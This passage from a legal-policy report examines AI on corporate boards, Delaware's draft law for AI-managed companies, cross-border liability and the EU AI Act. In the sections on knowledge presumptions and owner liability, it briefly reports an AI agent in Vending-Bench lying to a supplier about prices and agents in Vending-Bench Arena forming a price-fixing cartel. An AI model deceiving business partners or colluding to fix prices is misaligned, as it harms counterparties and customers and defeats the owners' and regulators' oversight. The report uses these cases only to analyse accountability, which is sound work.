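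- **Rival boards might use the same model.** US competition law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors. It is unclear how this would apply to two copies of a model. Even if the copies never exchanged information, they might recommend the same price rise in the same week. A board that uses the same model as its pricing agent could also share the agent's blind spots.

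Li acknowledges further risks, including biased training data and human directors who defer too much to the machine, and offers safeguards. Heminway remains unconvinced and would not suggest an AI colleague to the boards she serves on or advises. But she asks how much Li's idea differs from current practice, since directors already rely on general AI tools that nobody has adapted for board work.

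Giving an AI a vote on the board may matter less than giving it access to information. An AI director at Blue Bell that received the same papers as the other directors would also have read that the audit went well. Software without a vote, but with direct access to the laboratory results and permission to contact the directors, could have alerted them to the listeria. Such software would give a board much of what Li wants without changing who is responsible.

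### AI systems already in boardrooms

Most AI systems that companies have brought into their boardrooms only advise. The examples below come from Bana and Julka and from Birchall.

| System | Organisation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Vital, 2014 | Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment fund | Analysed biotech companies and had a vote on investments |
| Aiden Insight, 2024 | International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi | Non-voting observer |
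| Alice Ing, 2024 | Real Estate Institute of New South Wales, Australia | Adviser to the board |
| SKAI, 2025 | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund | Board member with a vote |
| Unnamed agent, 2026 | Lloyds Banking Group, UK | Helps plan agendas and analyse issues before meetings |

SKAI, which sits on the board of a Kazakh fund, is the clearest case of an AI system voting as a director. The fund's chief executive said it voted on every item at its first meeting. Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment broke national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. Its vote is mostly symbolic when the human directors agree. If it broke a tie, anyone who disliked the result would have a reason to challenge it, because the vote may not be legal.

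Bana and Julka describe a study in which researchers brought AI into executive meetings at the Austrian company Giesswein. The AI helped most by interrupting habits of thought and slowing discussion so people could reflect, but its usefulness depended on executives being willing to question its answers.

### How ready boards say they are

*AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports the results of the largest recent survey, which covered more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. The survey comes from IBM, which sells AI systems and tools for governing them.

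| What IBM asked about | Share of executives |
|---|---:|
| Their organisation has formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level | 98% |
| It has a board committee dedicated to AI | 26% |
| An AI-related incident reached the board or top management in the past year | 80% |
| It already runs AI agents in production | 35% |
| Its governance system is designed to scale with AI agents | 37% |

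Nearly every organisation says that its board is responsible for AI risk, but executives disagree about who answers when an agent causes harm. Only 17 percent chose the chief information or technology officer, the most common answer. This matters because, under the *McDonald's* ruling, an officer's duty to act on warnings mostly covers that officer's own area. If the sales chief and the technology chief each think the other is watching the pricing agent, each can plausibly say that the other was responsible for acting on the warnings.

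Among organisations where an incident had reached top management or the board, 40 percent said they had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Some incidents may have been too minor to need a change. The 80 percent figure does not show how often directors hear about a faulty agent, because the survey grouped agent failures with data exposure and security breaches, and included incidents that reached top management but not the board.

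Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Birchall reports that 49 percent of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should keep making as AI improves. Both companies benefit if boards feel unprepared, and respondents may make their own organisations sound better than they are.

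## Draft laws that let an AI agent manage a company

The directors of a Delaware corporation must be human, but many American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs), which don't need a board. An LLC's owners, called members, can choose almost any way of running the business and write it into a contract, the operating agreement. Some lawyers have argued for more than a decade that this freedom already lets software run a company with nobody in it. Officials in Delaware and Argentina now want to pass laws on companies run by AI agents.

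### Companies without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern set out the best-known method in articles from 2014 onward:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement that commits the LLC to follow a program's decisions and to continue without members.
3. The person leaves the company.

The LLC is still the legal person that owns the bank account and owes the debts, and the program gains no rights of its own. But because the operating agreement ties the LLC to the program's choices, those choices have much the same legal effect as an owner's decisions.

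Many state laws end an LLC that has no members. Under a uniform act that several states have adopted, this happens after 90 days. Bayern thought an operating agreement could override the rule in some states. Two LLCs could also own each other, so each would always have a member even though no person owns either. Matthew Scherer and other critics doubted that courts would accept this, since legislators wrote these laws for businesses with people behind them. The wording of some statutes supports Bayern's argument better than their purpose does, so the result might depend on how literally a judge reads them.

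John Nay, who heads the company Norm Ai, made a similar claim in a 2023 essay in *Science*. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) restates the claim that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company without a human in charge. The absence of a clear ban gives little assurance to a supplier who wants to know whether a contract will hold. Most owners don't need Bayern's method, because they can keep their LLC, let an AI agent make the daily decisions and still have limited liability, as long as a legal person holds the title of manager.

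### Companies governed by blockchain software

Some states have passed laws for companies that software partly governs. Their members typically hold digital tokens and vote on proposals, and a program on a blockchain (a ledger shared among many computers) carries out the result. Vermont passed an early law of this kind in 2018. Wyoming's 2021 law went further and let a company's founders give management to the software, provided someone could still update it.

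These programs mostly follow fixed rules, such as paying a supplier once holders of 60 percent of the tokens have voted for it, whereas an AI agent would choose the supplier. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that Delaware's proposal stands out because it would specifically allow AI agents to be company managers.

### Where Delaware's draft came from

Delaware wants to start with a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which selected businesses can work under relaxed rules for a limited time. The Delaware Department of State announced the plan in July 2025 in *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) and acknowledged that it would need legislation. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a sandbox subcommittee focused on corporate governance.

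In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted that a US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency with a steady value. Delaware Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox plan, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. A 36-page draft bill dated 2 June followed, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). Its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington.

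One part of the draft creates the sandbox, and the other creates the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, but a member of the subcommittee expects the General Assembly to take it up next year. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### Who can form an AIC, and who can deal with it

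Only a business or other organisation formed under Delaware law can apply to the sandbox. The draft's definition of an AIC's owner includes individuals, but an individual would have to form a company before applying. The applicant describes what it wants to test, the risks to customers and the public, and how it would shut the test down. It also has to swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the AI agent.

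A committee would then have 30 days to decide, with limited extensions. It would have ten voting members, including the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court. The governor and the Secretary of State would appoint six of the ten and could replace them at will. Nobody could appeal the committee's decision on an application.

An applicant can ask for exemptions from Delaware laws, regulations and licensing rules, but the agency that enforces a rule can veto an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection laws apply in full. Two people on the state committee that studied the plan told Spotlight Delaware that they couldn't predict which exemptions businesses would want.

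An AIC can have any lawful purpose except banking. When a reporter asked whether one could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" and added that he didn't think a company would do that. So the barriers to an AIC running a dangerous business are the committee's judgment and the capital the business needs.

The AIC may test its business only with other organisations, which the draft calls counterparties. It couldn't sell pumps to homeowners. Before dealing with a counterparty it must disclose, among other things:

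- who owns it, and the owner's registration number
- that the owner has a liability shield
- that Delaware does not endorse the business
- when the test will end
- where to complain

A counterparty that goes ahead after receiving this notice agrees to bring any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, a business court that decides cases without a jury. If the counterparty uses an AI agent to buy parts, the agent could receive the notice and complete the purchase in milliseconds, committing the company to sue only in Delaware without anyone having read the notice. Any appeal would go to the Delaware Supreme Court, whose chief justice or his designee sits on the committee that admitted the AIC.

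### One owner and one AI manager

An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member, and an AI agent that serves as its manager and legal agent. If the AIC loses its AI agent, the member must run the business itself and designate a new AI agent within 30 days. The member can name an individual to act for it, and that person's contact details go to the firm that receives legal papers for the AIC.

Delaware's draft blocks Bayern's method, because an AIC without a member dissolves and one AIC can't be the member of another. But an AIC may own property, and the draft does not expressly bar it from owning an ordinary LLC. That LLC could be the member of a second AIC, which could own another LLC that is the member of the first. The committee could refuse such an arrangement, but if AICs ever left the sandbox, the statute would have to prohibit it.

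An AIC lacks many of the protections that a corporation's shareholders have, because it has no shareholders besides its member. It has no board, and nobody can sue directors for poor oversight. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but until the company is being wound up, only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so the only party able to enforce those duties is usually the one that breached them.

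The AI agent must document every action it takes in a signed record, and an electronic signature is enough. The member must keep the records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. If the pump maker's pricing agent managed an AIC and changed 2 million prices a day, a 24-month test would produce about 1.46 billion signed records, far too many for anyone to read. An investigator could still find them useful after an accident, when they can be searched for the relevant order, but they do little to help a person notice trouble while it is happening.

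### The capital test

An AIC has to be "adequately capitalized", which has five parts under the Delaware General Assembly draft:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has sufficient capital for its businesses.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible ones such as pending claims, plus a minimum capital amount.
5. Its cash and similar assets at least equal that minimum.

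The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the drafters suggested no figure. Suppose the minimum is $90,000, and an AIC has $100,000 in cash and no debts. It passes the fourth part with $10,000 to spare. If a customer then makes a $15,000 claim and the AIC has to count all of it, the AIC fails that part until its owner adds more than $5,000.

The test applies at all times, and part of the owner's protection from liability depends on whether the AIC passed it when the harmful act took place. An AI agent that wastes $1,000 a minute would use up the $10,000 margin in ten minutes, so an owner whose company was properly funded in the evening could lose some of that protection by morning. A preset limit on the agent's spending therefore helps preserve the owner's protection as well as the company's money.

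An AIC can also be very profitable and still hold little capital. Its owner or the AI agent can decide to pay out everything above the required capital. If the AIC earns $5 million one year and pays it all to its owner, accident victims the next year can claim only against what is left, unless the owner knew that a payment broke the rules. Requiring capital "sufficient" for the business might prevent some of these payouts, but a court would have to decide how much is sufficient. The AIC may buy insurance but doesn't have to.

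### What an AIC knows and intends

A fraud claim against a company that uses AI agents faces a problem if no employee knew about the lie. Section 81-103 of Delaware's draft addresses this with two presumptions. An AI agent and its AIC are presumed to know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. The agent is also presumed to have intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

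If an AIC's agent lied to a supplier about the price it had been paying for soda, as Opus 5.5 did in Vending-Bench, its records would show the true price. A court would therefore start by assuming that the AIC knew the statement was false. The word "presumed" suggests that the AIC could try to prove otherwise, but the drafters didn't explain what evidence would be enough.

Both presumptions are broad. A strong model can derive a great many facts if asked the right questions. It might be able to infer from public filings that a customer is close to bankruptcy, even if it has never done so. The presumption about intent could also turn carelessness into intentional harm. An agent that sends a customer the wrong wiring diagram could foreseeably cause a fire, so a court would begin by presuming that it meant to cause one. That might help the victim prove a case but make it harder to collect damages,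 because liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the insured intended.

### When the owner has to pay

Neither presumption applies to the owner. Section 81-303 of the Delaware General Assembly draft starts from the usual rule that the member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. If the AIC had adequate capital at the time, a claimant also can't reach the member just by arguing that the AIC was its tool or its legal agent. Two exceptions apply even then:

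- The member used the AIC to commit fraud or a willful violation of law.
- The member caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

The first exception is broader than it looks, because the drafters defined "willful" to include cases where the violator should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. But the member must still have "used" the AIC for the violation. Suppose an AIC that sells pump parts joins a price-fixing cartel, as AI agents did in Vending-Bench Arena, and the owner never looks at its records. Selling parts is within the stated purpose, so the second exception doesn't apply. It is unclear whether the owner "used" the AIC to fix prices by switching on the agent and taking the profits. An owner who tells an agent only to maximise profit might well escape liability.

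The member also remains liable for its own conduct under ordinary law, as in any other LLC. If it carelessly gives the agent an outdated parts list, a person injured as a result can sue the member for negligence.

### An accident ten times the company's capital

Suppose the pump maker forms a Delaware LLC to serve as the member of an AIC that sells spare parts to factories. The AIC has the same $100,000 in cash, no debts and a $90,000 minimum. Its AI agent sends a factory the wrong pressure rating. A pump bursts and floods the bakery next door, and a court orders the AIC to pay the bakery $1 million. The bakery never dealt with the AIC or saw its disclosures.

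| Situation | AIC's own money | Paid by the member | Bakery's unpaid loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Member not at fault, and the shield holds | $100,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Member not at fault, but a court makes it restore the AIC's capital | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| Member let the AIC work outside its purpose, and has ample assets | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| Member let the AIC work outside its purpose, but has only $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $850,000 |

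The first row follows from the shield. The bakery might get slightly less than $100,000, because Delaware's $1,000 annual tax is paid first if an AIC can't pay its debts. The AIC must also cover the member's legal costs in many lawsuits, which would come out of the same $100,000.

The second row comes from a different part of the draft, which says the member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalized. The AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. Once the AIC owes $1 million, it needs assets of more than $1,090,000 to pass the test again, so the member would have to add more than $990,000. Of that, $900,000 would go to the bakery and the rest would restore the minimum. Read literally, the duty would remove most of the limited liability that the shield provides.

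But the shield also protects the member from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution". A court would have to reconcile these provisions, perhaps by limiting the duty to ordinary business losses or by treating it as a separate promise by the member. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive to take part, so the drafters probably didn't intend the duty to be a separate promise. A legislature could settle the matter with one sentence. The choice between the first two rows matters more to accident victims than almost anything else in the draft.

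The bakery could also argue that $100,000 was never enough capital for a business that can flood a building. If the court agreed, the AIC would have failed the second part of the test from the start. The bakery could then argue that the AIC was merely the member's tool, but it would still have to prove that.

In the third row, if the AIC's stated purpose was to sell rubber seals and the member knew that it had started selling pressure parts, the member is liable even though the AIC had enough capital. The same exception applies in the fourth row but is nearly worthless, because the member is itself a company with almost no money. An applicant has to prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the continuing duty covers only the AIC's capital, so the member could later pay out most of its own money, within the limits of ordinary company law. The bakery could try to sue the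 pump maker, which set this up, but it would have to show that the pump maker was careless or persuade a court to disregard the LLC between them.

### Supervision, secrecy and the end of the trial

The Secretary of State or a designee can suspend an AIC's owner from the sandbox at once and order the AIC to dissolve. They can act on reasonable grounds to believe that the owner is about to break the law, or in response to conduct harmful to Delaware's interests. The owner can appeal only to the committee that the Secretary of State chairs. Creditors and the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital, acting unlawfully or working outside its purpose. These powers are strong, but officials have to learn of a problem before they can use them.

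An AIC that is winding up can limit later claims by giving known creditors a deadline of at least 120 days to make their claims. It can give everyone else three years from a published notice, after which their claims end. If valid claims appear in time, the member has to return money it received in the winding-up, up to the full amount.

The public would see little of the trial, because records that businesses give to the committee are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee may publish interim reports and must publish a final one. An outside researcher comparing how often different AI agents broke rules would depend on what the committee chose to release. The committee can share the businesses' records with other agencies, including foreign ones. It can also make agreements with foreign regulators that let AICs work abroad and let foreign participants work in Delaware.

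The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24. The law would expire 36 months after enactment, which allows six months for setup. But the final report isn't due until six months after the last test period ends. If a test runs until the law expires, legislators could have to decide whether to extend AICs before they see the report. Some of the three-year claim periods could also outlast the law, and the draft contains no rule for those claims.

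### Argentina's bill

Argentina's bill, dated 29 May 2026, starts from a similar idea but reportedly assigns the risk differently. President Javier Milei has described a company that needs no humans, but the bill reportedly requires a human representative and a promoter, the person behind the company's creation, with unlimited liability. If so, people would still be responsible for the company's obligations even though they took no part in its daily work.

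In the flooded bakery example, unlimited liability would make the promoter responsible for the missing $900,000 without any proof of fault. If the promoter has the money, the bakery would do much better than in the first row of the Delaware table. But if a company with almost no assets could be the promoter, the bakery might end up with the same result as in the fourth row.

Unlimited liability would also make the entity less attractive. A business owner in Argentina who can use an AI agent inside an ordinary limited-liability company has little reason to give up that protection for the right to call the agent a manager. The entity Milei described would probably attract more founders than the one in the reported terms.

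### The dispute over AI-managed companies

Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, who wrote the article with Nay, is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the sandbox committee. She and Nay argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law is ready, and that a ban would fail. A legal entity gives people who are harmed someone to sue, and its records can be used to trace what the agent did. If the United States offers no such entity, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of courts. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee that studied the plan, said that no one is clearly accountable today when an AI agent's transaction goes wrong.

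Callahan's point is true of some agents but not most. When a known company uses an AI agent, contract law generally holds the company to the agent's deals, and Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's false answer. The hard case is an agent whose owner nobody can find. An owner who wants to stay anonymous won't give Delaware officials a name, a business plan and proof of capital, so the sandbox would mostly attract businesses that courts can already reach. The sandbox would still produce evidence about how AI agents behave as managers, but that evidence would come from unusually careful volunteers.

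Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield appeared too generous and its justification underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Zeberkiewicz answers that any LLC protects its owners from automatic liability for its debts. An AIC is stricter than an LLC in several respects, since its owner has to meet a capital test, accept presumptions about what the company knew and keep records of every action.

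Baker's criticism is strongest where the draft would protect owners from liability more than an ordinary LLC does. Courts deciding whether a company was just its owner's tool can normally consider many facts, including whether it had too little capital. Under the draft, adequate capital alone would defeat that argument. The owner can also profit from an agent's lawbreaking without having known about it. Making the owner repay those profits would address much of this while still protecting the owner from ordinary business losses.

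In Congress, the objection has been about safety and secrecy. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October asking for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. According to TechSpot, he warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The committee's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, has the phrase "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency" in its title. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

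Supporters can answer that the trial is small, temporary and closed to consumers, and that officials can end it at any time. This is a fair reply on scale, but the draft doesn't require anyone independent to test an AI agent before it starts managing a company. The committee only has to find that the applicant understands its innovation and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor and end it while protecting counterparties, who don't include people in the bakery's position.

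Comer's question about industry involvement also has some basis. Spotlight Delaware reported in June that it was unclear whether any large company had asked for the law. In July, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented the entity in an article titled *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. Norm Ai is Nay's company. The next day's version had a new headline but still described a public-private partnership "led by Norm Ai" that is developing the framework for industry. Outside expertise is useful for a law like this, but the outside contribution would be easier to judge if the state published who wrote which parts.

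Delaware has a financial interest in the proposal. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new entity could be "a huge benefit". At $1,000 each, 10,000 AICs would add $10 million, or about half a percent of what the state now collects in company taxes and fees. Delaware probably stands to gain more by remaining the place where companies choose to register. *Alternative Entities* (2026), a post on a corporate law blog, is skeptical and suggests that people may remember the proposal as the moment the AI craze "jumped the shark".

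The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to such companies on more basic grounds. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, he warned that AI systems could incorporate to gain the rights American law gives companies, including the right to spend money on politics, and then lobby for more rights. Hoel and Aguirre also treat the machine-run company, which they call an M-corp, as a danger. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, however, propose a human-owned version, the A-corp.

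A Delaware AIC is a weak example of what Harari fears, because its owner receives the profits, can replace the AI agent and can dissolve the company. If an AIC paid for lobbying, it would normally do so for its owner. But the draft allows any lawful purpose, for profit or not, so it doesn't rule out political work. The main obstacle would be a committee that could reject the applicant. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to be able to move AICs from the sandbox into Delaware's permanent law if the trial goes well. Founders could then form them without that committee's approval unless legislators added a similar check.

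## Which country's law applies to an agent that acts everywhere

Delaware's legislators could create the AIC, but they could not decide how a court in Brazil or Germany should treat it. Ordinary companies that trade abroad face the same problem, and courts have long experience with it. Much of the confusion comes from asking which country's law applies as if there were one answer. A single sale raises at least four separate questions:

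1. Which law governs relations among the company, its owners and its managers?
2. Which law governs the company's contracts and the harm it causes?
3. Which regulators may act against it?
4. Where can someone who wins in court collect the money?

AI agents make it harder to decide which country's law applies and to enforce it. Some courts look at where a company's managers work, but software has no fixed place of work. An agent can sell into 30 countries as easily as into one, so even a small company may have to deal with 30 sets of rules. An agent may also be able to move the company's money before anyone can collect what they are owed.

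### Place of incorporation or real seat

US courts settle disputes among a company, its owners and its managers under the law of the place where the company is incorporated. *Opportunism and Internal Affairs* (2018) describes this rule, known as the internal affairs rule, as the foundation of modern corporate law. Someone can form a company in Delaware, run it from Ohio and never visit Delaware. If shareholders sue its directors in Ohio, the Ohio court applies Delaware's law on directors' duties. The rule does not cover the company's disputes with customers or accident victims.

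Many European countries traditionally used the real seat rule instead, which makes a company follow the company law of the country where it has its real headquarters. Under this rule, a person who runs a business from Munich can't avoid German company law by registering it elsewhere. Kersting wrote in 2002 that many EU countries still applied the rule, although the European Court of Justice had cast doubt on it in the 1999 *Centros* case. There, two Danes had formed a British company to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement, and they planned to do all their business in Denmark. The court held that Denmark had to register the company's branch anyway. Under later rulings, a company formed in one EU country can generally run its business from another.

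The real seat rule still applies to some companies from outside the EU. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied it to a Swiss company run from Germany. German courts treat such a company as a partnership, or as its owner's personal business if it has only one owner, so the owners lose their limited liability. A treaty protects US companies from this in Germany. The owners of an AI-managed company from a country without such a treaty would be at greater risk of losing their limited liability.

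It is hard to find the seat of a company whose managers are software. A court could choose among at least three places:

- **The servers.** A hosting company can move an agent between data centres without telling its customer, so the law that governs the company could change overnight by accident.
- **The owner's location.** An AIC's owner has real control over the company. But if the owner is another company, the court has to find that company's seat too.
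- **The place of business.** This works for a café in Stockholm, but not for a company that sells software worldwide and has no staff.

The owner's location seems the best of these, because the real seat rule exists to stop people who control a business in one country from picking another country's company law. That test fails if nobody controls the company, as in Bayern's LLC without members. A court might then have to use the place of incorporation or refuse to recognise the company.

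The internal affairs rule avoids this problem because an entry in a company register stays where it is, but lawyers disagree about why other states should respect that entry. Oxford Law Blogs' *New Challenges to the Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2023) describes two incompatible justifications. The first is that a company exists only because a state created it, so no other state can change its terms. The second is that a company is a kind of contract between investors and managers, and the state's law is a template for it. The contract view leaves more room for exceptions, because courts sometimes refuse to apply the law that a contract names. A post on the blog Conflict of Laws similarly argues that a fixed connection to one place fits the view of a company as an artificial entity better than the contract view. An AIC is hard to describe as a contract between investors and managers, since it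 has one owner and its manager is software that can't agree to anything on its own behalf.

In 2024 New York's highest court declined to replace the internal affairs rule but left a narrow exception. Shareholders of FanDuel, a betting company incorporated in Scotland, had sued its board in New York, where a lower court applied Scottish law. They asked the highest court to weigh each place's interest in the dispute instead, and scholars of conflict of laws and scholars of corporate law disagreed about the request, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Rethinking the Internal Affairs Rule*. The exception may apply if a company has virtually no contact with its place of incorporation apart from being incorporated there, and New York has a dominant interest in using its own law. An AI-managed company whose only tie to a place is its registration there would come closer to that exception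 than FanDuel did.

### One sale in four places

Suppose a Delaware company sells pumps through an AI agent. The agent runs on rented servers in Ireland and uses a model from a supplier in California. It sells 50 pumps for $20,000 to a factory in São Paulo, but it gives the wrong pressure rating. A pump bursts and injures a delivery driver. The likely answers at each step are:

| Step | Company's inner affairs | Contracts and harms | Regulators | Collecting money |
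|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Delaware company gives the agent its task | Delaware law | The company can propose Delaware law in its contracts | Delaware and US federal authorities | Courts can reach the company, but its money may be elsewhere |
| The agent runs in Ireland | Delaware law, since a rented server is a weak sign of a seat | Hosting contract, probably under Irish law | Irish authorities, for example on data protection | The company owns almost nothing in Ireland |
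| The Californian supplier's model writes the offer | Delaware law | The supplier's terms, probably under California law | California and US federal authorities | The supplier has money, but its terms may cap what it owes |
| The factory in Brazil buys the pumps | Delaware law, which Brazilian courts generally accept | A UN treaty for the sale, and probably Brazilian law for the injury | Brazilian authorities | Easy against property in Brazil, but the company has none |

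The company's inner affairs cause the least trouble, because every court involved would probably look to Delaware. The other columns conflict in several ways.

The United States and Brazil have both joined the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, which covers sales between businesses in different member countries unless they exclude it. Writing "Delaware law" in the contract is usually not enough to exclude it, because the treaty is part of US law. The buyer's agent may also reply with terms that name Brazilian law. Under the treaty, a reply that changes important terms is a new offer. Two agents could exchange 100 such replies in a second, and a court would have to work out which one was finally accepted. Whether the treaty applies also depends on where each company has its place of business. If a company has none, its "habitual residence" is used instead, which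 is hard to determine for a company without people.

The injured driver never agreed to any of these terms. Delaware's draft would send an AIC's disputes with its counterparties to the Court of Chancery, but that clause couldn't bind the driver. Suppose a Brazilian court awards the driver $500,000 and the company has only $100,000. US courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation when they decide whether an owner must pay a company's debts, so Delaware's liability shield would probably protect the owner. Brazil's consumer code, which also protects bystanders hurt by a product, lets a court hold the owners liable when the company's separate legal status is an obstacle to compensation. The owner could therefore owe $400,000 in Brazil and nothing in the United States.

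If the owner has no property in Brazil, the driver has to ask a US court to recognise the Brazilian judgment. No treaty obliges US courts to recognise it, and each state applies its own rules. A US court can refuse if the Brazilian court lacked proper jurisdiction over the owner, who may never have dealt with anyone in Brazil. The driver could have the better claim under the law that governs the injury and still collect no more than the company's $100,000.

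Brazilian regulators can investigate a defective pump sold in Brazil, but they need help to search for evidence in Ireland, where the agent's logs are, and in California, where the supplier's records are.

The factory could have avoided most of these problems by agreeing to arbitration, in which private judges decide the dispute. The United States, Ireland and Brazil have all joined a treaty that requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. But the driver had no chance to negotiate such an agreement, so conflicts between legal systems do the most harm to people who never chose to deal with the company.

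### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to many companies outside Europe. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use them at work. *Article 2* covers any provider that puts AI systems on the EU market, wherever it is based, and deployers established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU.

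This test depends more on where the agent's output is used than on where its servers are. The Delaware company's Irish servers probably don't make it a deployer under the act, because it has no office in the EU and the factory uses the output in Brazil. If the agent ran in Ohio and screened job applicants for a warehouse in Germany, the act would apply.

The law is less clear when output reaches Europe by accident. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that one of the act's recitals, which explain its purpose, refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the binding article requires only that the output "is used" there. Suppose the factory in São Paulo forwards the agent's maintenance advice to a sister plant in Germany. Under the article's wording, the act covers the Delaware company even if the company never intended to do business in Europe. EU courts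 use recitals to interpret unclear rules but don't let them override an article, so a company can't safely rely on its intentions. But a literal reading of the article would let any customer bring a foreign seller under EU law by forwarding the agent's output to someone who uses it in the EU.

Many of the act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Some AI in regulated products is also high-risk, and the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives robots, drones and medical devices as possible examples. An agent that sells pump parts is probably not high-risk, but one that chooses whom to hire probably is. Andon Labs' agent Mona has already interviewed baristas in Stockholm.

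Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a company that deploys a high-risk system must, among other things:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities if it may pose a serious risk
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
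- tell workers before it uses the system in their workplace, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override or reverse their output, and halt them safely with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much. The act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

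These requirements only loosely fit an agent that acts at machine speed. If a hiring agent rejects 10,000 applicants in a minute, a trained employee with a stop button may not notice a fault until the agent has finished. The employee could still reverse the rejections, unless the company had already filled the jobs. The act requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy, which gives regulators a reason to demand automatic limits as well as a person who can stop the agent.

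An AIC could enter these fields in Europe only if a person had the authority to oversee its agent. Delaware's draft doesn't prevent the owner from giving someone that authority, so the two sets of rules are compatible. But the company would lose some of the savings from having no human manager.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

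| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 |

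Other high-risk systems put on the market before the rules apply to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company may switch its AI agent to a new model every few months. If each switch counts as a significant change, most agents will soon lose the exemption, but if it doesn't, a hiring agent from 2027 could stay exempt for years. The 2026 amendments also list "Agentic AI" in a set of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. The codes help show which assessors are competent to check an agent, but they give its deployer no new duties.

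The amendments also affect which regulator may act. According to Cuatrecasas, the EU's AI Office has exclusive power over most systems that come from the same company or group as their general-purpose model. If the Californian supplier sold a complete hiring agent built on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise it, but national authorities would usually be responsible if a different company built the agent on that model. The AI Office can impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover to make it cooperate.

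Such a penalty may be hard to collect from a company outside the EU. A foreign provider of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU, which gives officials someone to contact, but a foreign deployer doesn't have to. If a Delaware company has no office, money or representative in Europe, the act may cover its agent but give European officials no practical way to make the company pay. Officials would have more influence over its European customers, who could stop using the agent.

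### Where a company without people pays tax

Countries usually tax a foreign company's profits only if it has a sufficient presence there. Under the model treaty of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, this normally means a fixed place of business or a person who regularly makes contracts on the company's behalf. A salesperson who lives in another country and signs orders there can therefore create a taxable presence, but an AI agent that signs 1,000 times as many may not, because software isn't a person.

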